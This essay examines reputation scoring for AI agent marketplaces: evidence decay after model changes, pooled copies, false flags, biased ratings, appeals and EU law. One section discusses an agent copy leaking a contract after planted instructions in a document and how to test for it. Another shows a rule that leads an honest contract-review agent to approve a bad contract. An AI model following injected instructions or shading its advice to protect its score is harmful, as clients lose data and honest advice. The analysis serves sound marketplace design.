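D is 1% if the spelling correction changes the outcome for 2 of 200 test documents, and 35% if the new model changes it for 70. *RADE* uses D to find requests that need inspection, and warns that a change may be an improvement. D counts only changes in the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or asking a human for help. A translation with the liability clause reversed would still count as an answer, so the test documents also need known correct translations.

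A marketplace could also use D to decide how much of the old record to keep, for example by multiplying the old successes and failures by 1 − D. The Lisbon agent would then keep 99% of its evidence and its score of 0.95. This rule is far too weak for the Porto agent, because it shrinks the evidence without changing the proportion of successes. The table shows how long the Porto agent's score would take to fall below 0.8 under different rules.

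| Evidence the Porto agent keeps | Score after the change | Further jobs before it falls below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 jobs | 0.95 | About 147 |
| 65% of it | 0.94 | About 95 |
| The weight of 10 jobs | 0.88 | About 5 |
| None | 0.50 | None |

After a large change, it would be better to let an agent's old record count for only about ten jobs, so that new results quickly outweigh it. But the marketplace should count old failures in full until a new test shows that the operator has fixed their cause. Otherwise an agent with a score of 0.2 could return to 0.5 after its operator made a trivial edit.

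These measures work only if someone notices the change. Checking a service every hour with Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices they used, but the method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. On one large gateway to AI models, 23% of the services did. The marketplace could check the rest by regularly submitting test documents that look like ordinary jobs.

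Some proposals require retesting after every new version. *Recursive Governance* (2026) suspends an agent as soon as its model's version changes, and allows no exceptions for agents in its top two tiers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) treats all earlier evidence as expired until the agent passes new checks. If a retest took three days, an agent whose model changed 2.2 times a year would lose about a week of work. If the same rule applied to changes in instructions, an agent whose operator edited them every week would lose 156 days. The rule would also give operators a reason to delay security fixes.

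Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation: a change in capability, a measured drift in behaviour and a change to a component. A marketplace could use them to match the amount of testing to the size of the change. A corrected spelling mistake might need only a short automatic test, while a new model would need the full set of tests. The operator could keep the old version running while testing the new one, unless the provider had already withdrawn the old one.

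The testers also need oversight. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### A thousand copies

An operator can run a thousand copies of the translation agent at once, and each may do only five jobs before it disappears. That is too few to judge a single copy, but together the copies would have a record of 5,000 jobs, so it makes sense to measure skill by pooling the results of copies with the same configuration. Cairn, by Chard and colleagues, similarly gives each tool or agent one identity so that separate reports about it can be combined.

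But identical copies can behave differently. *IDs for AI Systems* gives three reasons: users can give copies different instructions, an attacker can take over one copy, and a copy can malfunction. It therefore allows incident records at several levels, including the individual copy, the user and the system version.

Suppose each of the thousand copies does ten jobs a day, and one copy leaks a contract. If the leak comes from a flaw that all the copies share, and the flaw causes one leak in 10,000 jobs, customers can expect about one leak a day. Suspending the copy that leaked would only reduce that to 0.999 a day. But if a customer caused the leak by planting malicious instructions in a document, suspending every copy would stop 10,000 jobs a day, and any competitor could cause the same shutdown by planting instructions in one document.

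The marketplace could freeze the copy that leaked and block all the others from sending files outside the system. It could then give the same document to twenty fresh copies in a closed test environment, along with twenty ordinary contracts. If the copies leaked ordinary contracts too, the fault would be general and the marketplace should suspend them all. If they leaked only the planted document, they would share a weakness that an attacker has to trigger, and the marketplace could keep the block until the operator fixed the weakness. If none of them leaked anything, the cause might lie in the original copy's memory or instructions. However, a leak that happens once in 10,000 jobs would probably not reappear in such a small test, so finding no leaks would not show that the other copies are safe.

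The penalty is a separate decision from the freeze. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. The translation agent's operator is like the contented twins because it collects the fees from all thousand copies. Losing one copy costs it 0.1% of its income, so if the operator was at fault, the penalty should fall on its whole business.

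Hu and colleagues also worry that somebody could clone a trusted agent by studying its answers, then run the clone without the original's history. But in a system that ties scores to identities, the clone would start with no score. Copies that an operator makes of its own agent are a greater concern if each one inherits the original's value cap, so they should share one cap as well as one success rate.

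## Who gets shut out unfairly, and what protects them?

Even if every rating is honest and no agent ever changes, some good agents will fall below a minimum score through bad luck. A marketplace might check each agent's last 20 jobs once a month and flag any agent that succeeded in fewer than 16. A good agent that succeeds 90% of the time averages two failures in 20 jobs, but at each check it has a 4.3% chance of being flagged because it failed five or more.

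Even at that low error rate, most of the flagged agents can be sound. Suppose 980 of 1,000 agents are sound and the other 20 succeed only half the time. The check flags practically all of the 20 bad agents and about 42 of the sound ones, so about two thirds of the flagged agents are sound. A sound agent's risk also builds up over time. If each monthly check covers 20 new jobs, the agent has a 41% chance (1 − 0.957^12) of being flagged at least once in a year.

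The simplest protection is to require more evidence before restricting anyone. The table compares three rules for the same 1,000 agents.

| Rule for restricting an agent | Sound agents restricted | Bad agents restricted | Jobs each bad agent fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 16 successes in 20 jobs | 42 | 20 | About 10 |
| The same result in two sets of 20 jobs in a row | 2 | 20 | About 20 |
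| Fewer than 80 successes in 100 jobs | 1 | 20 | About 50 |

The second rule seems the best compromise. A first flag leads only to a closer look, which spares nearly all the sound agents but allows about ten more failures per bad agent. The marketplace could cap the value of jobs in the second set to limit the losses from those failures. However, the figures hold only if failures are independent. If a sound agent's failures come in clusters, for example because one customer sends it a long run of unreadable scans, it will fail both sets more often than the table shows.

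### Newcomers

A marketplace can shut out a newcomer even if it never flags the agent, because individual clients have little reason to try unknown agents. Suppose the furniture maker expects to lose €50 by trying an unknown translation agent, and the resulting review would be worth €10 to it and to each of 19 later customers. The review would be worth €200 in total, but the furniture maker would get only €10 of that for its €50 loss, so it hires an established agent.

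Pallais (2014), *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, makes this argument about human workers and tests it in an online marketplace. She hired 952 randomly selected workers and gave them either coarse or detailed public evaluations. Being hired substantially improved the workers' later employment, and so did receiving a more detailed evaluation. The workers may also have learned from the job itself, which most AI agents would not. But learning on the job doesn't easily explain the extra benefit of a detailed evaluation, so that benefit is better evidence that good workers were missing out because employers didn't know how good they were.

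This supports paying for newcomers' trial jobs, and suggests that the marketplace should publish more than a star rating afterwards. Testing can also help newcomers find work. In *Job Search and Hiring with Two sided Limited Information About Workseekers Skills* (2021), jobseekers received skill certificates they could show to employers. Over the next three to four months, their employment rate rose by 17%, or five percentage points, and their weekly earnings by 34%. Some of the gain may have come from jobseekers learning their own strengths and applying for more suitable jobs. An operator can already test its own agent, so a certificate might help it less than it helped the jobseekers.

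### Agents that take the hard jobs

A translation agent might succeed with 95% of clean documents and 75% of scanned ones. The monthly check would flag it 0.3% of the time if it accepted only clean documents and 59% of the time if it accepted only scans, even though its skill would be the same. That would give operators another reason to refuse scans, and customers who had only scans would struggle to find a translator.

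The marketplace can correct for this by comparing each agent with others on the same kind of work. If agents succeed with 70% of scanned contracts on average, an agent given 20 such contracts would be expected to succeed with 14. An agent that succeeds with 15 is slightly better than average, even though the fixed rule would flag it.

Adjusting scores for job difficulty requires enough results to estimate the normal success rate for each kind of job. Someone other than the operator has to classify each job before it starts, because operators would otherwise describe their failures as hard cases. Adjusted scores can also hide information that customers need. A client with a scanned contract, for example, should know that even a good agent fails on a quarter of such jobs. It would make sense to show customers the unadjusted success rate and use the adjusted one to decide on restrictions.

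### Biased and hostile raters

Even a small share of unfair ratings can do damage. Suppose one customer in ten reports a failure regardless of what the agent delivers, perhaps because they dislike the operator's home country or work for a competitor. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will then appear to succeed 81% of the time, and its chance of being flagged at each check rises from 4.3% to 33%.

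Generous ratings can make this worse. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all listings on Airbnb have between 4.5 and 5 stars, so a marketplace has to set its threshold within a narrow band to separate good from bad. If an agent averages 4.8 over 20 ratings, changing one of them from five stars to one lowers the average to 4.6, so a single hostile customer could push the agent below the threshold.

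Ride-hailing companies already restrict drivers partly because of customers' ratings and complaints. *Fired by an App* (2023), a survey of Uber and Lyft drivers in California, describes drivers who suddenly lost access to work after a low rating or a complaint, and warns that customers' biases can affect who keeps working. According to The Root, the survey also showed that the companies removed drivers of colour at a much higher rate. One would expect this difference if biased ratings were the cause, but the difference alone does not prove that they were.

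A marketplace for AI agents could hide the operator's name and country until the customer has submitted a rating. It could also test a sample of the work that customers complained about. Hiding the operator costs little, but it won't help if customers can guess the country from the agent's language or prices. Testing costs money each time.

### Records that somebody else created

An agent can also lose access to websites because of what other users did. An agent's requests to a website come from an IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the internet, and security systems track the activity from each address. CircleID's *IP Reputation for AI Teams* explains that many agents share addresses through cloud providers or proxy services. If one user of a shared address triggers a security system, websites may start to distrust its other users too. The agent may first get more tests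 designed to tell humans from software, then error messages or incomplete data, and finally no data at all.

Switching addresses quickly tends to increase suspicion, because ordinary users don't do it. The article recommends renting addresses that no one else uses. Its author works for a company that deals in IP addresses, so he has an interest in this advice, but the problem he describes follows from how these systems work. The information is spread across many security services, so the operator has no single place to see or correct its record. A large company can afford its own addresses more easily than a student with one agent.

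Copied scores create a different problem, because one mistake can shut an agent out of every marketplace. Suppose ten marketplaces each check a sound agent on different jobs, and each has a 4.3% chance of wrongly flagging it. There is a 36% chance that at least one flags it, but practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten copy the same score, the chance of any flag falls to 4.3%, but a flag then applies at all ten. The average number of flags is the same either way. But a small operator could probably survive losing a tenth of its customers every few months, while losing all of them even once might put it out of business.

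Marketplaces could share the evidence behind a score and still set their own thresholds. A flag from another marketplace would then lead to a check of the agent rather than an automatic suspension. However, a dishonest agent might then be able to cheat on ten marketplaces instead of one, so automatic suspension would still be sensible for proven theft.

### When the right decision looks bad

A reputation system can also push a good agent into doing worse work. The best-known model of this, in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), is about a car mechanic.

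Each car that arrives needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants. A dishonest one replaces every engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done but not which repairs the cars needed. Suppose that the right repair is worth €100 to the customer, that the wrong one costs the customer €200, and that only 1% of mechanics are dishonest. The argument then runs as follows:

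1. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a dishonest one replaces all of them, so each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. After seven in a row, the probability is 56%. After eight, it is 72%.
2. A customer who expects honest mechanics to do the right repair will take the risk only if the probability of dishonesty is below about 67%. Eight replacements in a row would therefore end the mechanic's business.
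3. Imagine an honest mechanic who has just replaced seven engines, all of them worn out, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. The right repair would drive away all future customers. An unnecessary tune-up would harm this customer but prove that the mechanic is not one of those who replace every engine. If the mechanic values the next job at more than 75% of the current one, the tune-up is the better choice.
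4. Customers can work this out. After seven replacements, they know that an honest mechanic will do a tune-up and a dishonest one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either repair is right only half the time, which gives the customer an average loss of €50, so nobody hires the mechanic after seven replacements.
5. Seven replacements now end the business, so an honest mechanic with six has the same reason to do an unnecessary tune-up. The same reasoning applies to five, then four, and eventually to the first car.

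In one model of reputation, no customer ever hires the mechanic, even though 99% of mechanics are honest. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation in Markets* that this extreme result depends on customers always hiring a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but so rarely that the benefit to both sides shrinks towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

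An automatic rule can create the same pressure even though real customers don't reason through eight steps in this way. Suppose an agent reviews contracts and advises clients either to sign or to pay for a complete redraft. Some dishonest agents always recommend a redraft because they earn a commission on it, so the marketplace suspends any agent that recommends one eight times in a row. An honest agent that has seen seven terrible contracts is then better off approving the eighth, however bad it is. A client who knew about the rule would have good reason to distrust that approval.

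*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) shows that the problem arises only if customers are free to stay away and anything the expert does to attract them risks looking like bad conduct. Letting customers find out whether the repair worked solves the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate. The problem also disappears if enough mechanics would do the right repair regardless of the effect on their reputation. But if both they and dishonest mechanics are rare, they must vastly outnumber the dishonest ones.

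Ely and Välimäki also showed that the losses are avoidable when all parties have long-term interests. A motorist who needs one repair has no reason to hire a mechanic they distrust just to learn more about them, but a marketplace has reason to keep testing an agent because it will still be serving customers next year. To let an honest contract agent give unwelcome advice, the marketplace could keep sending it some work and pay a lawyer to check a sample of the contracts, instead of counting how often the agent recommends a redraft.

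*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found some evidence of a related pressure in California's vehicle emission inspections, where drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. These drivers punished the bad news itself, whereas customers in the mechanic model misread it as a sign of dishonesty. A contract agent that relies on customers' ratings could face both problems.

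### Who pays when a marketplace bars an agent?

A suspension mainly hurts the person or company the agent works for. If a marketplace suspends one of a company's forty similar agents, the company loses a fortieth of its income. A self-employed translator who has built a single agent loses all the income from it and still has to pay rent and software subscriptions.

No research yet covers operators in this position, but ride-hailing and delivery drivers have faced something similar for years. About 7.3 million Americans earn money through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, according to an industry group cited by The Star (2025), and few rules govern how the companies suspend them. Some drivers told the newspaper they had lost their accounts because of technical faults or misunderstandings. After a customer complains, the companies rarely tell the driver who complained or exactly when the incident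 happened.

*Driven Out By AI*, a report by the US campaign group ACRE, analyses a survey of 727 drivers who had lost their accounts in the previous five years. Futurism reports that 85% had received no warning and 15% were given no reason. Nearly two thirds fell behind on their bills, and 14% faced losing their homes.

These figures show how serious the consequences can be, but not how many of the removals were mistakes. Campaign groups ran the surveys, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. In New York, the evidence is disputed. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a civil rights group's survey in which most of the drivers who had lost their accounts had received no notice and could not successfully appeal. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers in appeals, said the data was wrong.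 It told Work-Bites (*NYC App-Based Drivers*) that its own process had won back more than 4,000 accounts in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber said it could not confirm the number.

The guild's 90% figure may not be representative of removals in general, because the guild may take on only the strongest cases. But if the figure is right, thousands of drivers lost income because of decisions that were reversed on review.

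### Reasons, review and second chances

An operator cannot challenge a restriction without knowing the reason for it. In its Colorado policy, Uber (2026) promises to give specific reasons unless this would put another user at risk. It also lets drivers request a review of most removals that last longer than seven days, and may consider a driver's length of service except after serious incidents.

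Detailed reasons for a restriction can reveal who complained. An Uber spokesperson told Work-Bites that the company tries to tell drivers enough to respond without identifying the rider. The risk is usually smaller when the complaint is about a translation rather than someone's safety, but a customer may still fear a hostile rating in return. The marketplace could describe the fault to the operator and let an independent reviewer see the document and the customer's name.

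Human review of every warning would be expensive, so it makes more sense to require it only before a suspension. In the first example, the monthly check flagged 62 agents. If each review takes an hour and costs €40, the marketplace spends about €2,500. Without review, the 42 sound agents would lose €21,000 in total if a wrongful suspension cost each of them €500. Review would therefore be worth its cost even if it cleared only an eighth of the sound agents. A value cap could stay in place during the review to protect customers if the decision is slow.

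Reviewers also have to investigate each appeal properly. The Asian Law Caucus, which helped produce the California survey, reports that only 3% of drivers who filed a complaint said that Uber or Lyft had investigated and adequately dealt with it. The Root also reports that, according to Uber, people evaluate each case in detail before removing a driver, and drivers usually receive several warnings. A marketplace could make such claims easier to check by publishing how many restrictions operators appealed, how many it reversed and how long that took.

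If the reviewer finds that a rating was false, the marketplace has to correct the score and notify anyone who copied it. This is difficult on a public blockchain. Under ERC-8004, a revoked rating remains visible, so a careless scoring service could keep counting it. Services that use these records should have to check for revocations before they restrict anyone.

Flags also need to expire. A sound agent with a 41% chance of at least one flag in a year has a 93% chance of at least one in five years. If flags never expired, almost every long-serving agent would have one, and customers would learn very little from it. Nichols and Fournier (1999), in *Recovering from a bad reputation*, describe how American cars' poor reputation from the early 1980s persisted among buyers. A bad reputation can last even longer in an automatic record, because flags stay there until someone deletes them or sets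 them to expire.

A permanent mark can remove the reason to improve. Levine (2021) studies a "trap" in which a party with a bad reputation has no reason to change, while one with a good reputation stays honest and keeps it. In a related model that Wolitzky describes, customers learn about quality only through breakdowns. After one breakdown, a firm permanently stops investing in quality because it has no reputation left to protect. An operator in that position might let its agent deteriorate or return under a new name.

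Flags that expire help cheats as well as unlucky agents, so the marketplace could remove a flag for poor results after, say, 100 satisfactory jobs but keep proven theft on the principal's record for much longer. Counting jobs instead of months would prevent an operator from clearing its agent's record just by waiting.

### What EU law offers an agent's principal

No EU law gives an AI agent a right to a fair reputation. Four laws could help the person or company behind it, but each has large gaps.

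| Law | What it offers | Whom it can help |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits on serious decisions that software makes alone, usually with a right to human review | Individuals, including the self-employed, but not companies |
| Regulation 2019/1150 on platforms and businesses | Reasons for a restriction, and usually 30 days' notice before termination | People and companies that offer goods or services to consumers |
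| Digital Services Act | Reasons for a restriction, and a free complaints process on larger platforms | People and companies, if the restriction is about content they provided |
| AI Act | A ban on some kinds of social scoring | Individuals only |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A platform may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly agrees. If the platform relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, relies heavily on it when deciding whether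 to enter into a contract. A service that scores agents could therefore fall under Article 22 even if it never suspends anyone. The protection applies only to individuals, so a self-employed translator whose only agent has lost its work could have a good case, but a two-person company would not.

These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the proposal, a platform could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position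 on 21 October 2026. But Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* noted in November that the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position, so the existing rules remain in force.

The Council's position also includes a new article that could matter more for copied scores. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that it would clarify when records under a pseudonym count as personal data. In line with an earlier court ruling, the same record could be personal data for an organisation that can identify the person, but not for one that has no realistic way to do so. A marketplace that knows who runs the translation agent would have to follow the GDPR. A scoring service that sees only a wallet address might not, even though its score could cost the same person their income. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR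 change on AI data use* cites critics who fear that user IDs and similar identifiers would regularly fall outside the law.

Regulation 2019/1150 fits suspensions better. A platform must explain a restriction by the time it takes effect, and all but small platforms must run an internal complaints process. There are exceptions, such as for repeated breaches of the platform's terms. The regulation protects companies as well as individuals, but only if they use the platform to offer goods or services to consumers. It would cover an operator that translates private letters, but not one that translates only supply contracts for businesses. The Council wants to repeal parts of this regulation too, so operators may lose some of this protection.

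The Digital Services Act is not limited to consumer sales. A marketplace must give specific reasons if it hides a listing or suspends an account because the operator's content is illegal or breaks the marketplace's terms. All but small platforms must also offer a free complaints process and may not let software alone decide complaints. The Act would clearly apply if the marketplace hid the translation agent's listing for making false claims about its qualifications. Whether it applies to a suspension for failing 5 of 20 jobs is much less clear, because poor work is not the same as unacceptable content.

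The AI Act's ban on social scoring is the least likely to help. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists prohibited practices among the subjects of the 2026 amendments, but the ban on social scoring remains. The ban is not aimed at a score that rates a translation agent for translation work, but it might apply if a bank's AI system used that score to refuse the agent's self-employed operator a mortgage.

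Ride-hailing drivers in the EU are better protected. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. But the directive covers people who do the work themselves, so it probably doesn't cover an operator whose software does the translating.

A two-person translation company that sells only to other businesses is protected mostly by its contract with the marketplace. Marketplaces have a commercial reason to offer fair terms. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are unlikely to hand important tasks to systems whose decisions they cannot contest, and that companies will need ways to resolve disputes between agents. A marketplace with no serious competitor has less reason to offer fair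 terms, because an agent's operator who dislikes the appeals process has nowhere else to go.
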